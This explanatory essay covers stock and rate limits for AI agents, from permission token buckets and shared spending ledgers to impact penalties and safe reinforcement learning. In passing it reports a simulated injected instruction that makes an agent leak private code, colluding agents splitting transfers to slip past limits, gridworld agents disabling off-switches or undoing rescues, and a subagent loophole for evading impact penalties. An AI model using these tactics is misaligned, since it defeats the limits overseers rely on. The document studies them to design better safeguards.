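A token bucket matches a queue exactly while the reviewers work at a steady pace. Suppose reviewers can check 40 pieces of agents' work a day and the backlog must not exceed 200. A bucket of 200 tokens that refills at 40 a day enforces this, because the number of missing tokens equals the number of pieces waiting. If the reviewers take a day off, the bucket still gains 40 tokens but the queue doesn't shrink. It is better to add a token each time a reviewer finishes a piece, because this caps the backlog itself.

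*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, October 2026) proposes applying a token bucket to an agent's permissions. The agent starts with few permissions and borrows others for a limited time, using up units from the bucket for every minute it holds them. In the paper's worked example, the bucket holds 600 units and refills at five a minute. Permission to read the code in one public project uses 1.5 units a minute, and permission to read and change it uses 12. Unless the owner approves more, the agent can use at most 900 units in the first hour and 7,800 in the first day.

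They then simulate an attack in which a hidden instruction tells the agent to collect its owner's private code. The agent requests access to another private project every minute. Each request makes later ones use more of the agent's budget, and this extra amount halves every 30 minutes, like the forgetting counter. The agent doesn't have enough budget left for the ninth project, and about ten minutes later the budget runs out and it loses access to the first eight.

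By then it has had plenty of time to read them. Because disclosure can take seconds, Parkinson and colleagues recommend a ban or case-by-case approval for any permission whose misuse nobody can undo. In their example, a separate rule with no refill stops the leak. Once the agent has handled both untrusted text and private data, it can't publish anything for the rest of the session, even after it has given up access to the data. They chose the numbers to illustrate the idea and have not yet tested it on real agents.

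### Apple's daily privacy allowance

A phone or computer can add random noise to each piece of data before sending it to the manufacturer, so that nobody can be sure what any one person typed. Differential privacy measures how much protection this gives. Each report has a privacy loss, written ε (epsilon), and the maximum increase in a person's risk from that report is proportional to exp(ε). If a device sends several reports, the overall loss is at most the sum of their losses.

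Apple introduced such a system in 2016 but did not publish its limits. Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, worked them out by taking the Mac software apart and watching it run. The loss for each piece of data was 1 or 2, which is within the range that researchers typically use. But the software renewed the allowance every day. For the four uses that Apple first announced, which included emoji and newly typed words, the permitted loss came to 16 a day. (One of the four did not yet work on the Mac, so the real maximum there was 6.)

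The factor exp(ε) is about 2.7 at a loss of 1 and almost nine million at a loss of 16, which leaves very little of the guarantee. If a limit of 16 renews daily, the permitted loss could reach 5,840 after a year.

Unused allowance also carried over, so somebody who typed no emoji for 20 days would have 20 emoji reports saved up. Carryover doesn't raise the maximum, which is 16 times the number of days either way. The flaw is the daily renewal. What Apple has learned about a person on Monday doesn't fade by Tuesday, so a counter for it should never reset.

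Apple had said publicly that it limited the number of submissions in each period, attached no identifiers to them and periodically deleted them from its servers. Leaving out identifiers might make it harder to combine one person's submissions. Tang and colleagues suggest that researchers study how much this helps. Deletion probably helps less, since it does not remove what Apple has already learned from the data.

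They asked Apple to publish its limits, let users adjust them, and set sensible defaults for the loss allowed per day and over a device's lifetime. They also found that the permitted daily loss had risen by at least 29 in a test version of iOS 11, the next iPhone software. A lifetime cap would have made this increase much less serious, because a higher daily allowance would only have used up the same total sooner.

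### The river and the word "daily"

US regulators made the opposite choice in a water pollution case, using a long period where the law named a short one. Under the Clean Water Act, states must set a "total maximum daily load" of pollution for rivers that are too dirty. For the Anacostia River in Washington, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approved an annual limit on pollutants that use up oxygen and a seasonal limit on those that make the water murky, but no daily limit on either. An environmental group challenged this in court and won on appeal in the D.C. Circuit (*Friends of the Earth v. EPA*, 2006).

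The EPA argued that the harm from some pollutants builds up slowly. Oxygen may take a year to run low, and murky water harms plants by blocking sunlight over a whole growing season. A river can therefore sometimes tolerate a large discharge on one day if the total for the season or year stays low. The local sewer authority added that its old sewers overflow in heavy storms, and that daily limits would force it to build separate pipes for rain and sewage at enormous cost.

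The D.C. Circuit held that "Daily means daily, nothing else", without deciding whether the EPA was right about the pollutants. It said the agency should ask Congress to change the law or stop classifying every pollutant as suitable for a daily limit. It added that a low enough daily limit, even zero, can always protect a river. In 2001 another federal appeals court had reached the opposite conclusion, calling the literal reading absurd because some pollutants are easier to control over a longer period. Seven months after the D.C. Circuit's 2006 ruling, Grumbles (2006) wrote to the EPA's regional offices in *Establishing TMDL "Daily" Loads* to clarify which period the agency expected them to use.

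The period over which a limit applies affects both the short bursts and the long-run total it allows. Suppose a river can take 3,650 tonnes of a slow-acting pollutant a year. A limit of ten tonnes a day keeps the river safe but forbids a storm overflow of 200 tonnes, even in a year when the total is low. Raising the daily limit to 200 tonnes allows the overflow but also permits 73,000 tonnes a year. A yearly limit of 3,650 tonnes combined with a daily limit of 200 tonnes solves both problems.

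A short period is therefore safe for a slow harm only if the limit is strict enough to block some harmless bursts, or if a limit over a longer period also applies. The ruling also suggests that if someone writes "daily" into a policy on AI agents out of habit, others may later enforce the word literally, whatever its original purpose.

### Fifty purchasing agents

A limit with the right period can still fail if it applies to each agent separately. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, September 2026) simulates a company with 50 AI agents that buy supplies. Each agent can place orders of up to $50,000 and has its own rate limit. The company is willing to risk losing $250,000 in a trading day.

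The simulated day has 1,000 steps. Usually an agent has a 0.05% chance of proposing a purchase at each step, but for 50 steps a warning of rising prices increases this to 5%. On average, the agents together propose about 24 purchases during the calm steps and 125 during the burst. A typical order is worth about $15,000. The company can recover an average of three-quarters of a purchase's value, and the rest counts towards the $250,000.

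Every purchase satisfied the individual limits, and the company exceeded its tolerance in all 300 runs. The overshoot grew with the number of agents.

| Number of agents | Average exposure with individual limits | Multiple of the tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Within $250,000 | Below 1 |
| 50 | $600,000 | 2.4 |
| 200 | $2.4 million | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | $12 million | 48 |

Together, the individual limits exceeded a safe total, since 50 orders of $50,000 come to $2.5 million. But dividing the tolerance equally would leave each agent only $5,000 of risk, too little for a typical order at the cautious prices Mohammadi uses. Only a few agents need to buy on most days, so fixed shares would block ordinary work and leave most of the tolerance unused.

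Mohammadi's solution is a shared ledger. Before any agent can buy, software outside the agents' control charges the ledger 52% of the order's value. The actual loss should exceed that amount only one time in 20. If the charge would take the total past $250,000, the software refuses the order. With the ledger, the company stayed within its tolerance in all 300 runs. However many agents there were, the average exposure was about $120,000, roughly half the tolerance, because the software charges 52% of each order while the average loss is 25%.

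The ledger also limited transfers that were split up. When colluding agents broke a $1.5 million transfer into many small orders, the individual limits let all of it through, but the ledger stopped it at $459,000, however small the orders were. Limiting each agent to 5% of the shared budget reduced the amount that got through to $200,000.

Charging before the purchase makes a big difference. A simple alternative is to stop all the agents once losses reach the tolerance. In the simulation, this overshot the tolerance by only 3% when the company saw its losses immediately, but exposure reached 2.2 times the tolerance when losses took 50 steps to appear.

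### Resets, blocked work and wrong prices

The ledger needs a reset too, and a patient attacker can exploit that reset. Mohammadi tested a campaign that spread its purchases over three windows, each with a fresh budget, and 72% of the campaign got through. A single ledger for all three windows, with one and a half times the budget, did not solve the problem, because it either stopped everything or made no difference. Mohammadi concludes that short windows limit bursts and longer ones limit campaigns. This test was a small part of the study, but simple arithmetic also shows the problem with resets, since a budget of $250,000 that renews every trading day permits $62.5 million over 250 trading days.

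Whether that is too much depends on what the company does with each day's purchases. If it insures or resells them by the evening, the exposure returns to zero and a daily reset fits. If it keeps them and bears the losses, the total grows and the company also needs a limit over a longer period.

The shared ledger also blocks legitimate work. All the routine purchases before the burst went through, but only 14% of those in the burst did. Routine work after the burst had to wait for the next reset. Doubling the budget let more purchases through, but up to a third of runs exceeded the tolerance.

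Two changes reduced this loss of work. In one test, a misbehaving group of agents used up the shared budget, and an innocent group completed only 48% of its work. Capping each group at 60% of the budget raised that to 89%. In another test, someone could approve up to 50 extra actions per window. This restored 93% of the work after the burst and added $75,000 of exposure, which the company had knowingly accepted.

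The ledger's usefulness depends on how accurate its charges are. If it charges four times too much, the agents complete only 5% of the proposed business, and the company will soon notice. But nobody will notice that it charges too little until there are losses.

| What is wrong with the prices | Runs that exceed the tolerance |
|---|---|
| The ledger charges half the correct amount | 32% |
| Colluding agents' final transfers are labelled refundable | 77% |
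| The burst cuts the average recovery from 75% to 25% | 59% |
| The same, but the ledger corrects its prices after five steps | 39% |

A correction that took ten steps was no better than none. The burst lasted only 50 steps, so the agents had committed much of the money before the new prices took effect.

Counting every order at its full value would avoid the labelling problem but block far more work. On a mixture of refundable and final orders, the ledger with correct prices allowed 1.8 times as much business as a cap on full value.

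All these figures come from a simulation in which Mohammadi chose the burst and the losses. To check whether real agents would act together, the study also examined 38,452 recorded runs from two public tests of AI agents. The outside action an agent took depended mostly on the task, not the agent. When agents doing different jobs met the same planted instruction, an average of 84% took the same action. This supports the idea of a shared trigger, although the runs came from tests and not from companies at work. The overshoot of 48 times depends on the simulation's invented numbers, but the more general result, that individual limits allow a total that grows with the number of agents, follows from simple arithmetic.

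### A cap on each submitter

A recent case with real people shows the same arithmetic. arXiv is a website where researchers post papers, usually before other experts have reviewed them. On 1 October 2026 it limited each person to two submissions per calendar month and three active submissions at a time. Submissions still rose from 40,363 in September to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

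The rule combines a rate limit with a stock limit. Under the rate limit alone, somebody could submit two papers on 31 October and two more on 1 November. The limit on active submissions means they can't submit the fourth until the moderators have dealt with one of the others.

The cap was mainly meant to share out volunteer moderators' time among authors. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small proportion of authors were taking up a disproportionate share of that time by submitting many low-quality papers. Other authors' papers could wait days or weeks as a result. Before AI, few people could write papers fast enough to cause this problem, and moderators limited them case by case. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the new rule a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and works out what to expect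 of authors who use AI.

October's record shows that a cap on each person does not cap the total. If 21,076 people submit two papers each, arXiv receives 42,152 without anyone breaking the rule. The number of people can also grow, although since January arXiv has required new authors to be endorsed by an existing one. The limit applies to whoever submits the paper, not all its authors, so telescoper (2026), an astrophysics blogger, expects large collaborations to get around it by having different members submit.

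The record does not show that the cap failed. Submissions had roughly doubled in two years, and at that pace about 41,500 papers would have arrived in October without the cap. The actual number was slightly higher, but one month is too little to judge by, and nobody knows how many would really have arrived. Because the cap is a rule about fairness, better evidence than the total would be whether the most prolific submitters now take up less of the moderators' time and whether everyone else's papers appear sooner.

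Rejected papers count towards the limit, as Avasthi (2026) complains. This makes sense if the aim is to protect moderators, who have to read a paper before rejecting it. In the cod fishery, by contrast, fish that crews threw back dead did not count towards the quota. Avasthi's broader objection is that the cap ties how much science people can publish to how much time volunteers have, even though AI now lets researchers produce real results much faster. A cap on total submissions would be more open to this objection, and it could also start a race to submit early in the month, like the race to fish.

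For AI agents, the count should cover everyone who adds to the same stock. Parkinson and colleagues attach the budget to the owner's credentials and make any helpers an agent starts share it, so an agent can't get a larger budget by starting more helpers. Mohammadi checks each purchase against separate budgets for the agent, its group and the company. Neither arrangement is enough when several companies add to one stock, such as fake accounts on a website, because the total could pass the ceiling even if each company's ledger were accurate. In that case, the website's owner is probably best placed to keep the count.

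## Writing the limit into an AI agent's objective

A ledger kept outside an agent can refuse an action once an allowance has run out. Designers can also put the limit inside the agent's objective, the score that the agent tries to maximise. One difficulty is that nobody can list every side effect in advance. An impact measure avoids the list by penalising changes to the world in general:

score = reward for the task − weight × impact

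*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) uses two examples to explain how a penalty for impact works. An agent that has to cross a room quickly might walk into a vase on the shortest path, but the penalty outweighs the small gain in time, so the agent goes round the vase. An agent making an omelette has to break eggs, but the reward for the omelette is large enough to outweigh the penalty.

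"Impact" can mean how much the agent has changed the world since it started, which is a stock, or how much its latest action changed the world, which is an addition to that stock. Research on impact measures does not use these terms, so this reading is an inference, but it helps to explain several odd behaviours that researchers have found.

### A budget measured in paperclips

In 2018 Alexander Turner proposed attainable utility preservation, which measures impact as the change in how well an agent could achieve a wide range of goals, including goals it does not have. Turning the planet into paperclips has a large impact by this measure because the agent could do little else afterwards. Gathering resources does too, because resources help with almost any goal.

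1. Choose a set of goals. In the full proposal, this is every goal that a computer could evaluate, with simpler goals weighing more.
2. For each goal, estimate how well the agent could achieve it after the planned action, and how well if it did nothing at that point.
3. Add up the differences, counting gains and losses alike as positive. The sum is the penalty.
4. Divide the penalty by that of a small reference action, such as signalling a device to make one paperclip. This expresses the impact in units.
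5. Add up the units for the whole plan, divide by a budget of N units, and subtract the result from the task score.

The task score runs from 0 to 1, and the penalty subtracts 1/N for each unit of impact. A plan that uses more than N units therefore scores below zero. Doing nothing scores at least zero, so the agent never chooses such a plan. The penalty thus caps a plan's total impact at N units, and below that cap each additional unit still lowers the score by 1/N.

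An agent could try to get a bigger budget by making the reference action more disruptive. Turner therefore adds a prohibitive penalty to any action that the agent expects will enlarge the unit, and always uses the smallest unit calculated so far.

In his worked example, the agent's task is to get a square painted. It can knock over a bucket of paint, enter a closet through a one-way door, or do nothing. The penalty covers four equally weighted goals: a painted square, an unpainted square, being in the closet and being outside it. The budget is one unit, and the reference action has a penalty of 0.5.

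| Action | Goals it puts out of reach | Penalty | Share of budget | Task score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Knock over the paint | Unpainted square | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Enter the closet | Painted square, being outside | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The agent knocks over the paint, which uses half its budget, and then does nothing.

### Keeping a record of past impacts

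The formula so far covers only future actions, so an unlucky agent can exceed its budget. Suppose pressing a button uses a tenth of the budget and raises the expected task score by 0.5. The agent presses it and nothing happens. When it plans again, the failed press no longer counts, so another press looks just as worthwhile as the first. If the presses keep failing, the agent will keep pressing even after the budget is used up.

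In Turner's solution, the agent keeps a running total of its past impacts and subtracts it from the score of every plan except doing nothing. After ten presses the total is 1, the highest possible task score, so doing nothing is better than any further action.

With the record, the budget becomes a cap on the cumulative total. The agent can never reduce the record, because every change adds to it. If the agent moves a chair and then puts it back, both moves count against the budget, although the room looks the same as before. This discourages the agent from cleaning up after itself.

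The record returns to zero at the end of each epoch, a period that should be far longer than the agent's plans. Turner's example is an epoch of 100 years, which makes the budget a lifetime cap for an agent that runs for five years and a rate limit of N units per century for one that runs for many centuries.

Turner warns that an agent might delay an effect until the epoch has ended. He also notes that the penalty captures less long-term impact as the end approaches. To counter such tactics, he suggests penalising any action that does not bring the agent closer to its goal, because an agent that is only doing its task has no reason to take such an action.

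Someone still has to choose N, and nobody knows beforehand what a given budget would allow. Turner proposes starting with a small budget and raising it slowly until the agent becomes useful. He accepts the objection that people could get greedy and keep raising the budget.

### A price on each step

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, use a simpler formula with no budget and no record:

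score for an action = reward − λ × penalty ÷ scale

The penalty compares the action with doing nothing at that step. The weight λ (lambda) is fixed, and the scale is the agent's total ability to achieve the chosen goals if it does nothing.

Like a tax on emissions, the penalty weight discourages each side effect but doesn't limit the total. Suppose opening an account earns an agent five points and incurs a two-point penalty. The thousandth account then adds a net three points, just as the first did. With a record of past impacts and a total budget of 100 penalty points, the agent would have to stop after 50 accounts.

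Dividing by the scale can weaken the limit further. If the agent's abilities add up to 100, a gain of one brings a penalty of 1% of λ, but once they add up to 1,000, a gain of ten brings the same penalty. An agent that gathers resources could therefore grow by a constant percentage at each step without a larger penalty. Turner acknowledged in 2020 that this scale reduces the penalty as an agent becomes more powerful, and proposed a different scale.

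### Choosing the baseline

Any impact measure needs a baseline state of the world to compare with the present one, and a way to measure the difference. Krakovna and colleagues use relative reachability, the average reduction in how easily the agent can reach each possible state of the world. For example, breaking a vase puts every state in which that vase is intact out of reach.

An older measure depends only on whether the agent could return to the baseline itself. It gives any irreversible change the maximum penalty, so once the agent has broken one vase, breaking 99 more adds nothing to the penalty. The measure therefore cannot limit how much damage accumulates.

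The baseline determines whether the penalty applies to a stock or to additions to it. The table applies this interpretation to three baselines and the 2018 budget.

| Design | What it measures | Does undoing a change help the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with the starting state | All change since the start, whoever caused it | Yes |
| Compare with a world in which the agent never acted | The agent's own standing level of change | Yes |
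| Compare with doing nothing at this step | The latest addition | No |
| Turner's budget with a record | The cumulative total since the last reset | No, it uses up more of the budget |

Penalizing an agent for differences from the starting state gives it a reason to stop other people from changing things. Krakovna and colleagues show this in a game where a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry person. If the person ate the sushi, the world couldn't return to its starting state, so the agent takes the dish off the belt to avoid the penalty. Similarly, if several parties add to a stock and an agent has to keep the whole stock down, the agent could try to stop the others from adding to it.

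Comparing the current state with a world in which the agent never acted avoids that problem, because the person would have eaten the sushi anyway. But it gives the agent a reason to undo its own work. In another game, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off a belt and break. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the agent is penalized at every step the vase stays intact. The agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to break.

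Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step removes this incentive, because the agent is penalized for the rescue only once and gains nothing by reversing it. However, everything the agent has already changed becomes part of the new baseline, so after 3,650 accounts, the comparison is between 3,650 and 3,651.

The step-by-step comparison can also miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues fix this by projecting what would follow from acting and from not acting, assuming the agent does nothing afterward, and comparing the results. They also point out that doing nothing can be a poor baseline. A driver who does nothing on a winding road crashes, so an agent at the wheel would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the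 crash would have spilled it anyway.

People sometimes want an agent to undo a change it has made. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) discusses an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. A step-by-step penalty that looks ahead counts the broken vase against the agent as soon as it opens the door, and doesn't reward it for closing the door. A penalty that compares the outcome with a world in which the agent never acted would reward closing the door, but it would also reward breaking a vase the agent had rescued.

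One proposed solution lets the agent undo any effect but keeps rewarding it for as long as the task stays finished. Lindner and colleagues object that the reward could outweigh new side effects, that many tasks have no clear end, and that the agent would gain a reason to resist shutdown. They conclude that the problem remains unsolved.

The solution may be easier when the limit is on a known side effect. If a company only wants to cap the number of open accounts, it can give the agent credit for closing accounts and none for undoing the task itself. This requires somebody to name the side effect, a step that impact measures are designed to avoid.

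### Results on small grids

Researchers have tested these designs mainly in gridworlds, simple games in which an agent moves around a small board. Turner and colleagues used five, each with one behavior the agent should avoid: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its own off-switch, putting a vase back on a conveyor belt after rescuing it, or blocking a pallet on its way to a person.

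| Design | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attainable utility, step by step | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Attainable utility, compared with never acting | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Attainable utility, compared with the start | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Relative reachability, compared with never acting | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
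| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The penalty used random goals, and as few as five were enough to prevent side effects. This supports the idea that the ability to achieve one goal is related to the ability to achieve many others. But the agent that passed every test had a perfect model of its game and could plan nine steps ahead. A version that learned by trial and error failed the off-switch test because it compared only one step and missed the shutdown that would follow.

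In experiments by Krakovna and colleagues, agents using the step-by-step baseline avoided the unwanted behaviour in the sushi, vase and crate games, with either relative reachability or attainable utility as the penalty. With the never-acted baseline, agents put the vase back under most versions of the penalty. One exception was a form of relative reachability that penalises only irreversible losses. Lifting a vase off a belt is reversible, so the agent incurred no penalty for it and had nothing to gain by putting it back.

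These results are good evidence about the incentives that each baseline creates. They provide little evidence about slow accumulation, because a run in the games by Turner and colleagues lasted at most 20 steps, which would leave little time for even a penalty that ignored all earlier side effects to fail.

### Power that the measure misses

Stuart Armstrong raises a more fundamental objection in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*. The penalty depends on what the agent itself could do in the future. If the agent builds another system (a subagent) and suitably restricts its own options, its measured abilities can stay the same while the subagent becomes powerful. With a step-by-step baseline, the original agent can then do nothing and incur no further penalty.

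The measurement covers one stock while the side effects accumulate in another. Turner had argued in 2018 that creating a powerful successor would count as a large impact, much as if the agent had become that successor. Armstrong's examples show that this does not always hold, and that an agent can sometimes get the same result without a subagent, just by restricting its own future actions.

With the never-acted baseline, an agent can use a subagent to gain more power than the penalty should allow, but not to escape a penalty for becoming too weak. Armstrong therefore thinks the loophole is more damaging to attainable utility preservation, which tries to limit power, than to relative reachability, which tries to preserve options.

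Turner replied in 2020 with a new version that penalises the agent only for becoming better able to achieve its own goal. He argued that an agent seeks power to achieve its goal, so any trick that kept the penalty low would also make the power useless to the agent. Armstrong answered that doing nothing still carries no penalty, so an agent that had already built a subagent could avoid all later penalties by doing nothing. Turner largely agreed. The objection had survived several redesigns, which he took as a sign that it was harder to fix than earlier problems, but not as strong evidence that it was insurmountable.

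Since his 2018 proposal, Turner has warned that it is a mistake to treat a reward function as the agent's goal, because rewards shape what an agent learns but do not determine what it will pursue. Even a perfectly written cap in the reward may therefore not produce an agent that respects it, which is a reason to count the stock independently as well.

### Caps on a known cost

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect rewards. In safe reinforcement learning, each action may also have a number called a cost, which the designer limits. For the agent with the accounts, the cost of an action could be the number of accounts it opens. This method requires someone to name the side effect, but it makes the choice between a stock limit and a rate limit explicit.

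*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven kinds of limit. The table uses invented numbers to show four forms for an agent that takes 10,000 steps. Other reviews describe one of these forms, a cap on the average.

| Limit | What it guarantees | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total of 500 | The average over many runs is at most 500 | A total of 5,000 in one run out of ten, if the other nine add nothing |
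| Average of 5 per step | The long-run rate is at most 5 | A total of 50,000, possibly in large bursts |
| At most 5 at every step | No single step adds more than 5 | A total of 50,000 |
| Total of 500 in every run | No run exceeds 500 | All 500 in the first step |

A cap on the expected total is one of the most popular forms of limit, partly because it has the same mathematical structure as the reward. It suits a company that runs thousands of similar agents and cares about their combined effect, provided that their bad runs don't coincide. It is unsuitable if one run can do unacceptable harm. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car that stays in its lane only on average.

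A limit on the average is a rate limit, while a limit on the sum can protect a stock. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates a limit on the sum with an electric car, which cannot use more energy than its battery holds before it reaches a charging station. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also describes a limit on the probability that the total exceeds a threshold. This allows a few runs to exceed the threshold but controls how common they are.

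### An allowance the agent can see

Wachi and colleagues prove that, when no step can reduce the total, capping the total is equivalent to capping each step at whatever remains of the allowance. If an agent has used 480 of its 500 units, for example, its next action can add at most 20. A rate limit can therefore enforce a stock limit if it tightens with every unit added.

For this to guide the agent's choices, the agent has to know how much is left. Sootla and colleagues include the remaining allowance in the agent's state, the information on which it bases each action. After each step,

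new allowance = (old allowance − cost) ÷ γ

Here γ (gamma) is a discount factor that makes later costs count for less. The agent incurs a heavy loss at each step when the allowance is below zero, so it can learn to be more careful as the allowance shrinks. In theory, the best strategy would stay within the cap in every run if the loss were infinite, but in practice the loss is a large finite number, so the guarantee is only approximate.

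The agent may also exceed the cap while it is still learning. Wachi and colleagues list this method among those that guarantee safety only after training converges. If the side effect is permanent, most of the training should therefore happen in simulation.

The discount factor, γ, can turn the cap back into a rate limit. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the allowance is 500. An agent that adds five units at every step has (500 − 5) ÷ 0.99 = 500 left after each one, so it can continue forever. If it waits for 1,000 steps, its allowance grows to about 11.6 million. Discounting matters little in short runs, but a long-running agent with a permanent side effect needs a γ of exactly 1.

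Discounting is also a poor way to represent an effect that fades, because it enlarges the room the agent has left, whereas fading frees up room the agent has already used. The forgetting counter is a better choice.

Even without discounting, the agent could use its whole allowance at once. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a limit for each action based on the remaining allowance, the remaining time and the circumstances. The simplest such rule could divide the remaining allowance by the number of steps left. With 100 units and 50 steps left, the agent could add up to two units at the next step.

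Some actions also commit an agent to using more of its allowance later. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) describes a method that calculates in advance whether the allowance left after an action would be enough to finish safely, and rules out the action if it would not. Under this method, an agent with 20 units left could not start a job that will need 30, even if the first step uses only one.

These guarantees can require a lot of computation. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) cites research on caps that must hold at every step in every run. That research includes methods for planning within such caps, but also proofs that some versions of the problem are computationally hard.

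### Tests on language-model agents

*Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) caps a language model's expected discounted cost, treating the choice of each word as an action. Several papers from 2026 track how much of an allowance a language-model system has left, but mostly to limit what the system itself consumes. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) gives each agent a fixed budget of tool calls and generated text, and updates what is left after every step. In *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), agents choose among tools with different prices under a hard budget.

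In *SeqRoute* (2026), a system chooses a small or a large model to answer each question in a conversation. Each unit of text costs ten times as much from the large model, and the session ends when the budget reaches zero. *Web Agent Agentic Reinforcement Learning Decision Model Under Multi-Cost and Failure Risk* (2026) is closer to a limit on side effects because it includes a budget for an agent's web requests. According to the paper, most earlier methods handle a single cost over a short period, while web agents accumulate several kinds of cost over long tasks.

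The same methods could in principle cap the number of accounts opened or files published, though this is an inference from the fact that they only need a value for how much each action counts toward the limit. A limit on tool calls is also easier to enforce than one on side effects, because software can count the calls exactly.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, tested a penalty based on attainable utility preservation on language-model agents. Several weaker models score each action the agent might take, and the penalty is the total difference between those scores and the scores of a cautious baseline action. The weight λ adjusts itself after every step:

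new λ = old λ + η × (harm − target)

Harm is between 0 and 1, and η (eta) sets how quickly λ changes. With a target of 10% and η at 0.1, one full violation raises λ by 0.09 and each harmless step lowers it by 0.01, so nine harmless steps cancel one violation.

They tested this in MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based adventure games in which a player can often get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored its options. The table shows averages from ten runs of 100 steps in one of the games. Violations count only if the player had a less harmful option.

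| Target rate of violations | Actual rate | Reward in the game |
|---|---|---|
| None set | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the least harmful action | 0% | 35.0 |

The agent stayed close to its targets, and the 15% target did not measurably reduce its reward. It slightly exceeded the 5% target, probably because 100 steps were too few for the early violations to average out. Overman and Bayati prove that the average rate eventually falls to the target or below, even if circumstances change in the worst possible way. The proof assumes that the baseline action is harmless and that somebody measures the harm after each step, though a limited delay in measuring only slows the adjustment.

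This is a rate limit, so with a target of 10%, the agent may commit about 1,000 violations in 10,000 steps. Overman and Bayati warn that the method is less suited to very rare catastrophes. For a permanent side effect, a designer could count violations and allow only the baseline action once the count reaches a cap. Later good behavior would not lift this restriction.

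## Limits on resources that AI systems acquire

Impact measures are meant to limit an agent's overall power. Much of that power comes from resources a company can count individually, such as computers, money, accounts and access rights. Some of these last longer than others, so they need different limits. The limits in the table are inferred from the rules for effects that fade and effects that stay.

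| Resource | When it goes | What to limit |
|---|---|---|
| Rented computing time | When the lease ends | Machines rented per day, or running at once |
| Hardware bought outright | Over several years, as it ages | The amount held |
| Money | When somebody spends it | The amount held |
| Accounts and access rights | When somebody revokes them | The number held |

Rented machines are like the accounts that closed after 30 days, so a rate limit works as long as the leases can't get longer. For purchased hardware, whether a rate limit is enough depends on the length of the plan, as it does for nitrous oxide. A chip that loses a fifth of its usefulness each year loses most of it over a ten-year plan, but is practically permanent for a six-month project.

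Agents can also turn one resource into another. An agent returns a rented machine when the lease ends but keeps the money it earned with it. An agent allowed to hold at most $2,000 could spend any excess on computing time for next year. It is safer to measure all resources in one unit, such as replacement cost, and cap the total.

### Expiry dates

Access rights last because somebody has to remember to remove them. With an expiry date, they disappear unless somebody renews them, so a lasting resource becomes a temporary one. The number of valid keys settles at the number issued per day multiplied by how long each one lasts, which gives

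longest safe lifetime = ceiling ÷ keys issued per day

If agents receive four keys a day and no more than 60 should be valid at once, each key can last 15 days. Expiry also reduces the damage from forgetting. If nobody remembers to renew a key, someone's work stops and that person will complain, but a key without an expiry date stays valid until someone remembers to revoke it.

Expiry achieves nothing if agents can renew their own keys, so each renewal should need approval or count as a new key. Expiry also doesn't undo what an agent did with a key, such as creating a second account that has no expiry date.

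A similar idea exists for computing power. *How to not build AGI*, part of Anthony Aguirre's 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, describes chips that carry out only a licensed amount of computation and then need new permission. If each licence is small, the issuer can switch a model off by withholding the next one. A licence could cover a period of time, which runs out even if the model is idle, or a number of operations, which could build up like any other stock if unused.

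### Resources that produce more of themselves

Money that an agent reinvests at 5% a month doubles in about 14 months. The table starts with $1,000 and assumes that the agent could earn 5% a month throughout.

| Limit | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of at most 5% a month | $1,796 | $5,792 | $18,679 | $348,912 |
| At most $50 added a month | $1,600 | $2,800 | $4,000 | $7,000 |
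| Holding of at most $2,000 | $1,796 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |

A cap on percentage growth and a cap on the amount added allow the same $50 increase in the first month, but over time the first permits exponential growth and the second permits linear growth. Only a cap on the total holding stops the growth. Percentage limits are a poor fit for resources that compound because they treat large and small holdings alike, so the permitted increase grows with the holding.

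A resource can grow and fade at the same time, as when an agent uses ageing chips to earn the money for new ones. If the stock grows by a fraction g of itself each month and loses a fraction δ, the formula for the sustainable rate becomes

sustainable rate = (δ − g) × ceiling

With a ceiling of 1,000 units and δ = 0.1, growth of 5% a month cuts the sustainable rate from 100 units a month to 50. Once growth outpaces fading, even a rate of zero is unsustainable. For example, with 5% growth and 3% fading a month, the holding doubles about every three years with nothing added from outside.

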